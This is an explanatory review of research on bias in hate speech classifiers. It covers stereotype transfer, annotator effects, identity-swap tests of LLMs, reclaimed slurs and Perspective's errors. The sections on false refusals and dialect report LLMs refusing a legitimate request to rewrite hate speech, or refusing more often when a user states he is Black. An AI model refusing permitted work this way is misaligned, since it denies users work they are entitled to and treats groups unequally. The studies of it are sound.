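Associations closer to abuse might predict errors better than links between gender and science. Elsafoury's *Thesis Distillation* (2023) describes a measure of "systematic offensive stereotyping", a consistent association between marginalized groups and profanity. Elsafoury's *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models* (2023) found this bias in every language model tested and concluded that it affected how fairly the models detected hate speech, but found no strong evidence that it affected their overall performance. Standard debiasing methods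 reduced the bias for some groups and increased it for others. The language-model part of the work covered only three models, so a correlation across them could easily arise by chance. Associations with profanity also differ from those in BullySpace, which connected groups with ordinary objects.

Steed and colleagues named the general idea the "bias transfer hypothesis" in 2022. According to a literature review in *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), their study and most others of fine-tuned models found little transfer from pretrained associations to the finished system. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) was more hopeful. The researchers first trained a language model on one task with a penalty for biased behavior, then removed the part that produced the labels and fine-tuned the rest on another task without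 the penalty. The reduction in bias carried over in experiments that included hate speech and toxicity detection.

The results can be reconciled. The first stage penalized biased behavior on a task, such as classifying text, so the model may have carried over a better way of classifying rather than fewer stereotypes. A model can learn to put less weight on the word "gay" when judging hostility without losing any of its stereotypes about gay people.

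### What a correlation can hide

A correlation between two poor measures will be weak even if the things they are supposed to measure are closely related. The standard correction in statistics describes the loss:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability is 1 for a perfectly consistent measure and 0 for pure noise. If the true correlation is 0.6 and each measure has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation should be only about 0.3. With 19 models, an observed correlation of that size would usually not be statistically distinguishable from zero.

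*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared many measures of upstream bias in pretrained language models and found that they often disagreed, even when they differed by as little as a sentence template. If two tests of stereotyping rank the same models differently, at least one of them cannot be a good guide to errors in classifiers built on those models. The paper recommends testing the finished application as well.

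Better measures can find a link that earlier ones missed. *RPAM* (Hodel, West and Caliskan, 2026) gives a language model a phrase such as "These words are associated: man and" and measures how likely the model is to continue with each word on a list. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, so they show how strongly the model favors a word such as "math" over the others on the list. Pleasantness scores measured this way for 399 words had a correlation of 0.73 with the ratings that the same model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, gave when asked directly. However, most of the words had nothing to do with social groups, and rating a word's pleasantness is much closer to the upstream measure than judging a message is. Reliable measurement alone can't explain why pronoun systems followed the vectors so much more closely than hate speech detectors did in Katô and Miyao's experiment.

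Strong correlations also require careful interpretation. Sivakumar and colleagues studied models that receive instructions in a prompt. They tested four models from the Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral families on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations. Upstream, they checked which occupation the model rated as the more probable continuation. Downstream, they asked the same question as a multiple-choice prompt. At both stages, they calculated how much more often the model chose each occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female.

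The upstream and downstream results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. In a separate test with questions about people, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.47 for sexual orientation. An earlier paper, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), found that the gender correlation stayed strong even when the prompt told the model to be fair or biased.

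These figures are weaker evidence against the earlier studies than they seem, because both stages used the same sentences and the same model, so the second stage partly repeated the first in another form. Sivakumar and colleagues say they make no claim about cause. A high correlation also shows only that the same occupations lean male or female in both stages, not that the bias remains equally large. The smaller Llama model relied on the stereotype mainly when the sentence left open which occupation the pronoun referred to. In those sentences, its average bias hardly changed, going from 46.0% upstream to 48.7% with a simple prompt and 45.9% with worked examples. When grammar and meaning settled the question, the bias fell from 27.7% upstream to 7.3% with a simple prompt and 5.6% with worked examples.

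A test on newer models suggests how far a stereotype's influence can fall when other evidence is available. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight LLMs, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, using Chilean surnames that suggest upper-class origins. The models first estimated how likely people with each surname were to have attended a prestigious university or school. They then scored candidates for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid whose surnames changed while their qualifications stayed the same.

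Seven of the eight models clearly associated the elite names with higher status than common names. Gemini's estimates differed by 62 percentage points, yet its decisions, like those of most of the others, were practically identical for the two kinds of name. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a group. The correlation is less informative than the near-absence of any effect on decisions, because if no model favors elite names much, there is little variation for the associations to predict. These candidates came with relevant qualifications, though, while a moderator's program may have to judge "put on a wig and lipstick" with no information about the sender or recipient, which is more like the ambiguous pronoun sentences.

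### The people who write the labels

A trained detector also learns from human labels, which can make it treat groups unequally even if it starts without any stereotypes. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023) examines this effect in three studies, using a social psychology theory that sorts stereotypes by warmth (how friendly and trustworthy people consider a group) and competence (how capable they consider it).

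In the first study, 857 American adults rated eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews and gay people, for warmth and competence. Each then labeled 56 posts from Gab, a social network, as hate speech or not. The researchers chose posts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. People applied more hate labels to posts about groups they considered more competent, about 3% more for each point on the eight-point competence scale, or about 23% more from the bottom of the scale to the top. They also disagreed less with other participants about those posts. Warmth made no significant difference to either result.

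This suggests that annotators are less likely to label a post as hateful when it is about a group they look down on. A detector trained on such labels would learn to miss abuse of that group. But the study is correlational, so something else about the participants, such as their politics, might influence both their ratings and their labels. The posts were also unusually ambiguous, and stereotypes may have less effect on how people judge obvious abuse.

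The second study covered the full Gab collection, in which 18 trained annotators had labeled 27,665 posts. Since nobody had recorded these annotators' opinions of the groups, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used GloVe to measure how closely each group's name was associated with words for warmth and competence. Annotators again disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups with low scores, but this time posts about groups with low competence scores were more likely to get a hate label. The researchers suggest that training had made these annotators more alert to abuse of marginalized groups, or that the posts about those groups were in fact more hateful. The study can't rule out the second explanation, which would mean the labels were accurate.

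For the third study, the team trained three kinds of detector 100 times each, using a random 80% of the posts each time, and counted errors on the remaining posts. The table gives the association between each stereotype score and each kind of error. A minus sign means more errors for groups with lower GloVe scores.

| Error and stereotype score | BERT | RoBERTa | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, warmth | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
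| False alarms, competence | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.09 |
| Misses, warmth | −0.04 | 0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Misses, competence | −0.10 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

All three detectors over-flagged posts about groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent, but their misses followed different patterns. BERT and the word-count detector missed more hate speech that mentioned groups stereotyped as incompetent, while RoBERTa missed more that mentioned groups stereotyped as competent. BERT flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual" or any of several other group words. It missed 49% of the hate speech that mentioned "homosexual", its highest miss rate for any group word. Predicting only that BERT would treat sexual minorities badly would have been correct for both words but too vague to show which error to expect.

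The statistical significance is probably overstated, because each post appeared in about 20 of the 100 test sets and the analysis counts each appearance separately. The effect sizes are also hard to interpret. The signs for false alarms are more convincing because they agree across three methods.

The third detector is the most useful for finding the cause because it counted words, with no pretrained vectors or language model from which it could have inherited stereotypes. It still over-flagged posts about the same kinds of groups, so the Gab posts and their labels must have been enough to produce the pattern. The annotators may have been biased, or certain groups may have appeared mostly in hateful posts. The association was stronger for BERT, possibly because pretraining added to the problem, but BERT differs from a word counter in too many other ways to be sure.

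Two earlier findings fit this explanation. Dixon and colleagues reported in 2018 that detectors trained on social media posts tended to classify "I am gay" as hateful. The BullySpace team's YouTube classifier risked the same error by using "queer" as a sign of abuse. This error can arise even when every label is accurate, and one remedy is to balance the training data. A year later, a team led by Maarten Sap studied how annotators judged African American English. According to the summary in *Socially Responsible Hate Speech Detection* (Vargas, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023), dialect influenced the annotators' decisions, and detectors trained on their labels could pass the bias on. In this case the labels were wrong, and a detector could learn the bias from examples in which annotators had mistaken a dialect for rudeness, even without any stereotype about what Black people do.

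Vargas and colleagues varied both the text representation and the training data. They took 300 pairs of sentences about gender or race, such as "Women are always too sensitive about things" and the same sentence about men, and checked whether each detector gave both sentences the same label. When trained on the same English tweets, BERT gave different labels to 10% of pairs, a word-count method to 9% and fastText to 3%. When fastText was trained on Brazilian Instagram comments and tested on translated pairs, the figure rose to 16%. Both the representation and the data seem to matter, though changing the data also changed the language. A detector that looked only for words on a list of offensive terms gave different labels to just 1% of pairs, but it ignores most of the words that distinguish the sentences.

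Their measure treats any difference in labels as bias, which is a particular problem for the insults that BullySpace was meant to catch. "She will be good at pressing my shirt" invokes a stereotype that "he will be good at pressing my shirt" does not. A detector that recognized the insult could reasonably flag only the first sentence, but it would then score worse on this test than a detector that flagged neither.

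### From trained detectors to prompted LLMs

Speer's experiment shows that word vectors can produce unequal treatment even when the labels are fixed, and the word-count detector shows that labeled posts can produce it without pretrained vectors. For hate speech, though, the experiments that adjusted stereotypes by degrees found at most a weak effect, while the evidence that training data matters is more consistent. A detector built on biased vectors therefore doesn't necessarily make biased errors, and it may learn to make them even if its vectors are fair.

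How much of this applies to an LLM classifier depends on how it was built. If a company fine-tunes an LLM on labeled messages, the annotators' judgments and the mix of examples can affect it much as they affected BERT. If the company only writes a prompt, there are no task labels to cause errors. Human judgments could still have influenced the model indirectly, since developers use human ratings to train LLMs, but none of these studies traced errors in harassment detection to such ratings.

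The vector experiments are harder to repeat on an LLM. Speer could replace GloVe with Numberbatch and keep the same word list and training method, but switching to a different LLM changes the model's knowledge, training and way of following instructions together. A closer equivalent would change only one association inside a single LLM, such as the link between makeup and women. Researchers would also have to check that the change hadn't damaged the model's general understanding, because a model that no longer connects lipstick with women might stop flagging friendly remarks about makeup but also fail to recognize the wig message as an insult.

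In the prompted studies, the Llama model relied on stereotypes when a sentence was ambiguous, and surnames had little effect on the newer models' judgments when the prompt included qualifications. If harassment detection works the same way, stereotypes should have the most influence on how models classify short messages without context, and the gap between groups should shrink when the prompt includes the earlier conversation or says how the two people know each other.

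## Controlled tests of LLM classifiers

An identity-swap test changes only the name of a group in the sentence that researchers ask an LLM to label, which is easier than changing a single association inside the model. If a classifier labels a sentence about Muslims hateful and the same sentence about women harmless, the rest of the wording cannot explain the difference. The test shows which groups the errors affect and in which direction, though not why the label changed. Researchers can then compare these errors with what BullySpace's design would lead them to expect.

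### The same sentence about seven groups

Wang and Song took their sentences from HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 English test cases that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. Each of its 29 parts tests one ability, such as recognizing hate in altered spelling or distinguishing a slur used as an attack from the same slur used with affection. Many of the sentences come from templates with a gap for the name of a group. Wang and Song used the 421 templates that HateCheck fills in for all seven of its groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these, 325 produce a hateful sentence whichever group is named, and 96 produce a harmless one.

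In September 2026, they asked four LLMs to label each sentence, state their confidence and give a brief reason. The prompt did not define hate speech. Across the full suite, every model had a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of hateful and harmless sentences it labeled correctly) above 0.95.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates where the label depended on the group | Excess misses for women (percentage points) |
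|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 |

The last column compares each sentence about women with its own copies about the other groups. Let e(t, g) be 1 if the model mislabels template t when it names group g, and 0 if it gets the label right. Then

excess error for g = the average, over all templates t, of [e(t, g) − the mean of e(t, h) for the six other groups h]

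For example, Hy4 mislabeled "I really can't stand women like you" but caught the same sentence about every other group. On this template, women score 1 − 0 = 1, and each other group scores 0 − 1/6, or about −0.17. One such template among 325 adds about 0.3 percentage points to the women's average, so an excess of 8.3 points is equivalent to about 27 such templates.

Hy4 missed 32 hateful sentences about women. If all of them came from the shared templates, it missed 9.8% of the hateful sentences about women and about 1.5% of those about the other groups. Most were not subtle. Eight expressed dislike or disgust, four used profanity, and three attributed something bad to women, as in "Women are just so sickening." Another nine had altered spellings. Hy4 tended to miss a sentence and its misspelled version together, so the 32 misses are not fully independent, and the published margins of error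 are probably too narrow. This hardly matters for Hy4, whose interval of 5.4 to 11.2 points is far from zero, but it does matter for GLM, whose interval is 0.4 to 3.1 points.

DeepSeek had the highest accuracy and the second-largest gap, while MiniMax had the lowest accuracy and the smallest gap. A company that chose a model by accuracy alone would not have noticed the gap. None of the four models missed hateful sentences about gay or trans people significantly more often than the same sentences about other groups.

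### The reasons the models gave

Wang and Song also compared the reasons the models gave when they assigned opposite labels to the same wording about different groups. Hy4 attributed "I have so much disdain for these women" to personal dislike, but it called the version about trans people hateful because it targeted a protected characteristic. GLM described "I really am just going to murder that woman" as exaggerated frustration and the version about a trans person as an explicit threat. On 30 templates, Hy4 missed the sentence about women but caught the same sentence about other groups. In 22 of them, it denied that the sentence about women targeted a group, or treated it as personal, while citing protected status for at least one other group. DeepSeek did the same in 9 of its 16 such templates.

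These reasons may not be why the models chose their labels. The prompt listed the label before the reason, so the models may have justified labels they had already given. A model that labels an attack harmless must also give a reason, and "it's personal" is an obvious one. Hy4 showed the same contrast in 9 of the 15 templates on which it missed a sentence about immigrants. The counting method may also have inflated the result. Wang and Song searched the reasons for set phrases, and the phrases they counted as personal included "toward a woman" but none that named the other groups.

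The models' other errors are further evidence that they did not consistently label personal attacks as non-hateful. All four labeled "You are human garbage" and "She should be killed" as hateful, although HateCheck counts both as non-hateful because neither names a group. The models' stated reasons are good evidence that they applied different standards to identical wording, but weak evidence of what caused the difference.

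To test whether the gap arose because the models did not know that attacks on women count as hate speech, Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6. Neither change was statistically significant, and both gaps remained clearly above zero. The definition may still help modestly, since the margin of error for DeepSeek allows a reduction of up to 4.1 points. Hy4 applied the definition much more strictly to immigrants, whom the definition does not list, and cited that omission when it missed 13 sentences it had caught before.

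### Over-flagging and reclaimed slurs

GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but part of this gap arose because HateCheck does not have the same harmless sentences for every group. For example, 81 of its templates test reclaimed slurs, and these exist only for some groups. On the 96 shared templates, GLM's excess for Black people was 3.6 points, and the lower end of the margin of error was just above zero. The models' false alarms about gay people also came mostly from reclaimed slurs and from homonyms, harmless words that look like slurs.

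Wang and Song conclude that most of the differences in over-flagging came from the make-up of the test. For these models, then, the name of a group was mostly not enough to trigger a false alarm. This is less reassuring for people who use reclaimed slurs, because the comparison leaves out the kind of sentences they write.

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) use pairs from HateCheck to show that a classifier has to distinguish attacks, such as "That's only natural for a queer like you", from harmless uses of the same word, such as "We fought hard for queer rights". They note that the four systems Röttger and colleagues tested in 2021 correctly labeled only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly.

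### How this compares with BullySpace's expected errors

BullySpace's design suggested that harassment detectors would over-flag friendly talk about makeup, clothes and gender, especially among LGBT people. The clearest result in Wang and Song's test was that the models let through open hostility toward women, which is the opposite kind of error and affects a different group. The models also did not over-flag harmless sentences about women to any significant degree.

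The false alarms about gay people fit the prediction better, since both the group and the direction of the error match it. But a slur, or a word that looked like one, triggered them. They resemble the Time Out team's YouTube classifier, which counted "queer" as a sign of abuse, more than they resemble the assertion that girls use lipstick.

HateCheck could not have tested the prediction about lipstick, because every sentence in the seven-group comparison names its target, while the wig message names no group and depends on who receives it. A closer test would keep the message fixed and change the information the model gets about the sender or the recipient. Wang and Song used English templates instead of real posts and tried only one definition, which also limits how far their result generalizes. All four models came from Chinese companies, so the result may not hold for American or European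 models.

### Gender-queer speech

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) did vary the information models were given about the sender. They took tweets containing reclaimed slurs by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, turned them into 109 templates, such as "intergenerational [slur] friendships are soooo important", and inserted eight different slurs. Six gender-queer annotators judged whether each post would be harmful if a member of the slur's target group had written it and if an outsider had. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful from a member and 82.4% from an outsider. BullySpace faced the same difficulty with the salon question.

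The models tested were three language models that are now long out of date (GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral) and two older toxicity classifiers. When the prompt did not identify the author, GPT-3.5 flagged 97% of the posts that would be harmful if a member wrote them, but only 18% of its flags were correct. Given how few of the posts were harmful, it must have flagged about four fifths of the harmless ones, so it did only slightly better than a program that flagged every post would have done.

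Telling the models that a member of the group had written the post raised the best F1 score only slightly, from 0.36 to 0.39. Adding four worked examples with step-by-step explanations helped more, raising GPT-3.5 to 0.47 and LLaMA 2 to 0.53. When the prompts gave no information about the author, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each LLM's scores, but no more than 5% in the annotators'. Its influence on the models declined as the prompts gave more context, which supports the idea that models rely less on crude associations when they have better information.

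Dorn and colleagues emphasize that F1 was lowest, at 0.24 or less, for the 464 posts whose wording made it clear that the author belonged to the group. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because F1 falls when harmful posts are rare. Every recall figure for these posts is a multiple of one fifteenth, which implies that only 15 were harmful. By the same arithmetic, GPT-3.5 flagged about 60% of the harmless posts here, compared with about 80% in the full set. The clues to the author's identity therefore seem to have helped, but the error rate was still far too high.

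Dorn and colleagues started from tweets that Detoxify, one of the two older classifiers, had already scored as highly toxic. These are difficult cases, so the error rates should not be applied to ordinary conversation. Still, of these tests, this one most closely matches the prediction that classifiers would over-flag LGBT people's friendly talk.

Slang without slurs may be easier to classify than reclaimed slurs. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, includes a small test of harmful-speech detection, with 790 examples covering 316 terms. Detoxify did better on this test than on the posts collected by Dorn and colleagues, where its F1 was 0.25 for group members and 0.59 for outsiders. *SLAyiNG* infers that reclaimed slurs are especially hard for classifiers like Detoxify. But half of the *SLAyiNG* examples are harmful, compared with under a sixth of the posts in the in-group test, and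 that difference alone would raise F1.

### When members of a group disagree

A classifier can be right about a reclaimed slur only if there is a right answer. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people to judge posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. The annotators agreed little more than they would have by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.06 for the anti-Black slur, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.21 for the slur against women. The annotators in Dorn and colleagues' study had agreed much more, but they worked from a detailed definition of harm. Chance and colleagues gave no training, and they recruited through networks for AI researchers, so their volunteers may not be typical. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to treat a few members'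 labels as the view of a whole community.

The team also compared the annotators' judgments with scores from Perspective, which Google is retiring. For two of the three slurs, the scores matched the judgments more closely when the annotators assumed an outsider had written the post. Dorn and colleagues had similarly concluded that LLMs seemed to treat every post as if an outsider had written it.

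*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose LLMs, including GPT-4o, and four systems built for moderation on the same 300 posts. None of the eight reliably agreed with the annotators, and all of them did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. The moderation systems were not consistently better than the general-purpose models. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Similarly, HateCheck's definition left most of Hy4's gap for women in place.

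The result for Black communities calls for caution because it concerns the slur on which the annotators agreed least. Combining such divided judgments into one label produces an unreliable standard, with which even an excellent classifier would often disagree. The comparison also relied on rough conversions. For example, Chance and Chang counted any "unsafe" verdict from Meta's LlamaGuard 3 as a judgment that the slur was derogatory, although LlamaGuard can also flag a post for sexual or violent content. The annotators had to assume that the post's author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt only described the task to the models. If the result holds up, the most serious over-flagging affects a group that BullySpace had no assertions about.

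### Commercial moderation services

Many websites buy moderation from a large company instead of prompting an LLM themselves. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited Perspective and services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, using more than five million queries sent between March and August 2024. Most of the companies did not disclose what kind of model they used, so the audit is only partly about LLMs.

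In its identity-swap test, the team replaced a word for a marginalized group with a word for the corresponding dominant group and measured the difference in hate score. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service and every sample, more than words for any other group. "Gay" had the strongest effect, raising scores by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for women and Black people had smaller effects. Words for Latino people usually produced slightly lower scores than words for white people.

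This result matches the group and direction that BullySpace would suggest. It also shows a general effect of naming the group, which did not appear in Wang and Song's test. The identity word is again the likely cause. Hartmann and colleagues covered words one at a time to see how the score changed, and found that terms such as "gay" and "jews" contributed heavily to false alarms. They suspect that "gay" appeared mostly in hateful examples in the training data, which could also explain the errors of older detectors.

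The team also found that the services moderated posts about women more accurately than posts about any other group. This seems to contradict Wang and Song, but the two studies made different comparisons. Hartmann and colleagues compared words for women with words for men, while Wang and Song compared women with six other groups that often face abuse. The word "women" might raise a hate score slightly more than "men" but much less than "gay" or "Muslims". A classifier with that tendency would produce few false alarms about women and more misses. No one has tested this explanation on the same systems, and differences between the models or the sentences could also explain the results.

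The services had much more trouble with implicit abuse, the kind BullySpace was meant to catch. The table compares Civil Comments, a collection of longer, mostly explicit comments, with ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set of sentences that often imply an insult without using a slur.

| Service | Hateful comments missed, Civil Comments | Hateful sentences missed, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 51.9% |
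| Google | 1.8% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's published miss rate for ToxiGen is probably too low, because the accuracy published beside it implies a miss rate of about 54%. Google missed few explicit comments partly because it also flagged many harmless ones. Of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample from ToxiGen and another collection, and judged that 7% to 12% of each service's misses were not hateful.

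Hartmann and colleagues report that the commercial services were especially likely to miss implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people. BullySpace's design would suggest the reverse, since the only stereotypes written for it were about LGBT people. The services therefore made both kinds of error with this group, wrongly flagging some text that contained the word "gay" and missing some insults that did not.

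The researchers reviewed 928 false alarms and sorted them by type. Neutral sentences containing an identity word made up 6% to 27% of false alarms, depending on the service, and rebuttals of hate speech made up 6% to 9%. Reclaimed slurs accounted for 10% of OpenAI's false alarms, 6% of Amazon's and 4% of Microsoft's, but none of Google's or Perspective's. Because these figures are shares of each service's false alarms rather than error rates, a service could have a small share for reclaimed slurs either because it handled them well or because it made many other mistakes.

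### Different models, different labels

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, found large differences in how seven systems score the same hateful sentences. Models trained on similar text should make similar errors if stereotypes in that text determine how they go wrong. The study used 7,668 sentences, into which Fasching and Lelkes inserted the names of 125 groups, including slurs for some of them. The average score on a scale from 0 to 1 ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for the moderation service of Mistral, a French AI company. The sentences about Christians scored 0.97 with Mistral's service and 0.59 with Perspective. For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2.

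Some of this reflects differences in the systems' scoring scales. A score of 0.6 from Perspective may not mean the same as 0.6 from Mistral's service, and two systems with different scores can still give the same final label. So Fasching and Lelkes also examined the score at which each system switched from "not hateful" to "hateful". For the LLMs, this point varied with the group in the sentence. The dedicated services from OpenAI and Mistral switched at the same score for every group, but their scores already differed between groups, so a fixed cut-off does not guarantee equal treatment.

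On friendly sentences without slurs, five of the seven systems gave average hate scores below 0.02. Mistral's service and Perspective averaged about 0.1, and some of their highest scores were for positive sentences about white nationalists. These results give little support to a general expectation that classifiers over-flag friendly remarks about minorities.

The systems disagreed sharply about friendly sentences that contained slurs. On sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people" with racial slurs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation service gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14. Fasching and Lelkes call such sentences implicit hate speech. Given the disagreement Chance and colleagues found within communities, it is hard to say which system was wrong without knowing who was speaking. All seven systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions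 may agree more. The result still makes BullySpace a less useful guide, because a single precedent cannot predict opposite errors in two systems.

### Dialect

A writer's grammar and spelling can reveal their background even if they don't name any group. Older toxicity classifiers over-flagged African American English, partly because annotators had mislabeled it. Two studies from 2026 show that current LLMs still react to dialect, but neither tested toxicity classification.

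Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, measured what ten LLMs associate with the speakers of a dialect. They took 260 African American English tweets and their Standard American English equivalents from an existing collection, then added versions in Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Each statement appeared in a prompt about choosing a tenant, accepting a neighbor or picking a roommate, and the researchers measured how likely the model was to continue with various adjectives. For each adjective, they calculated

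q = score(adjective after the dialect) − score(adjective after Standard American English)

The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so a positive q for "risky" means the model associates the word more strongly with the dialect speaker. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin drew more negative adjectives than Standard American English in all ten models, and Pidgin fared worst. Nigerian Standard English did better than Standard American English when the prompt concerned tenants, but worse as the relationship became more personal. An LLM translated the Nigerian versions, so although two native speakers checked them, they may differ from how Nigerians write.

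These biases are upstream of classification decisions, about which Abdullah and Orji make no claim. Earlier experiments found only weak links between a model's associations and its hate speech errors, so a model that associates a dialect with an untidy roommate will not necessarily label a joke in that dialect as harassment.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found a reaction in the opposite direction when they asked two LLMs to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user's message began by stating that he was Black. When the request was in African American English and did not mention race, refusals fell almost to zero. The researchers suggest that safety training makes models cautious about explicit identity words but not about dialect. They used only one request in each dialect, so the effect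 might depend on that wording, and they tested only two fairly small models. They also measured refusals, not how models label posts, and a model that refuses a dialect speaker less often could still flag the same person's messages when used as a moderator.

The closest recent evidence about labels comes from Hartmann and colleagues, who classed between 1% and 7% of each service's false alarms as errors involving dialect. Calculating an error rate for dialect posts, and comparing it with the rate for standard English, would also require knowing how many harmless dialect posts each service labeled correctly.

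### Refusals to rewrite hate speech

A classifier can also rewrite hate speech politely, and an LLM that refuses to do so treats a legitimate request as harmful. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave nine LLMs this task and found refusal rates from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the dataset. For each kind of target, they divided its share of the refusals by its share of the data, so a ratio of 1 means that refusals were in proportion. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex.

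The low figure for gender and sex is consistent with Wang and Song's finding, since in both, the models reacted less strongly to attacks on women than to attacks on several other groups. But Im and colleagues did not hold the wording constant. The models refused texts more often when the texts were more toxic, so the ratio for gender may be low only because the datasets' texts about gender were milder.

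## Evidence from systems in use

Perspective is the best-documented detector used on real comments. It is a classifier trained on comments that people had labeled, and it scores each new text for how likely readers are to find it toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, report that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that publishers including The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

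### Perspective and the names of groups

In 2017, Robyn Speer tried pairs of harmless sentences on Perspective and published the scores on the ConceptNet blog.

| Sentence | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Hello, my name is … | Emily: 4% | Shaniqua: 21% |
| Let's go get … food | Italian: 9% | Mexican: 29% |
| … is a major world religion | Christianity: 37% | Islam: 66% |

Speer conceded in April 2018 that Perspective was not built on word2vec, but maintained that it had learned the same biases anyway. Perspective's team instead attributed the higher scores for names such as "DeShawn" to the way the system handled unknown words. They said its vocabulary included typical white American names but not names such as "DeShawn". If that is right, the system had no hostile association with "DeShawn", but comments containing the name would still have scored higher. The explanation doesn't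 work for the other two pairs, because "Mexican" and "Islam" are common words that the vocabulary almost certainly contained.

A score of 66% doesn't mean that two thirds of readers would object, because Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective, adjusted the scores to a collection of texts that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike a real comment section. Many researchers counted a text as toxic only if it scored above 70%, and none of Speer's six sentences reaches that. Even so, mentioning Islam could push a mildly heated comment over that threshold.

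In August 2017, Perspective also gave "I am a man" a toxicity score of 0.20 and "I am a woman" a score of 0.42, according to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020), which found Perspective much improved three years later. Nobody can repeat the 2017 checks on the same model, because Jigsaw retrained it without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic.

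Perspective is still running as of early December 2026, but its last day is December 31, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service and says that demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

Perspective's errors may persist in language models after Perspective itself is no longer used. Developers have used it to filter language models' training data, as Google and DeepMind have both reported. Since Perspective over-flags LGBT people's writing, such a filter would remove a disproportionate amount of it, including friendly uses of reclaimed slurs. A model trained on the remaining text would have fewer chances to learn that those uses are friendly. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues argue that this harms the resulting models, but they do not measure the effect in current LLMs. If they are right, an older detector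 can pass on its errors by removing counterexamples from the training data, even if it passes on no stereotype.

### Drag queens' tweets

BullySpace could not distinguish a taunt about wigs from a joke between gay friends. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) offers the nearest parallel from real conversation. The study used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens, and many of the queens received higher toxicity scores than white nationalists did. When the researchers read the tweets, they found words that outsiders would take as insults but that had other meanings in LGBT speech. Linguists call this mock impoliteness, and the study describes it as a way of coping with hostility.

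*Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* (Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues, 2022) repeats one of the study's examples, in which Darienne Lake congratulates another performer: "So proud of this bitch. Love seeing you on @AmericanIdol."

The comparison with white nationalists is a slightly unfair test of Perspective. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion, and a racist can write politely. Some of the low scores therefore reflect what Jigsaw set out to measure. The high scores are harder to defend, since a performer who gets a message like Lake's has no reason to leave. However, the study measured only scores and did not observe any site deleting the tweets.

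The result fits BullySpace's expected pattern in both the group affected and the direction of the error. But Perspective was triggered by swear words and slurs, whereas BullySpace would have been triggered by mentions of wigs. A message from a drag queen saying only "love the lipstick" would have been a better test of BullySpace's particular weakness.

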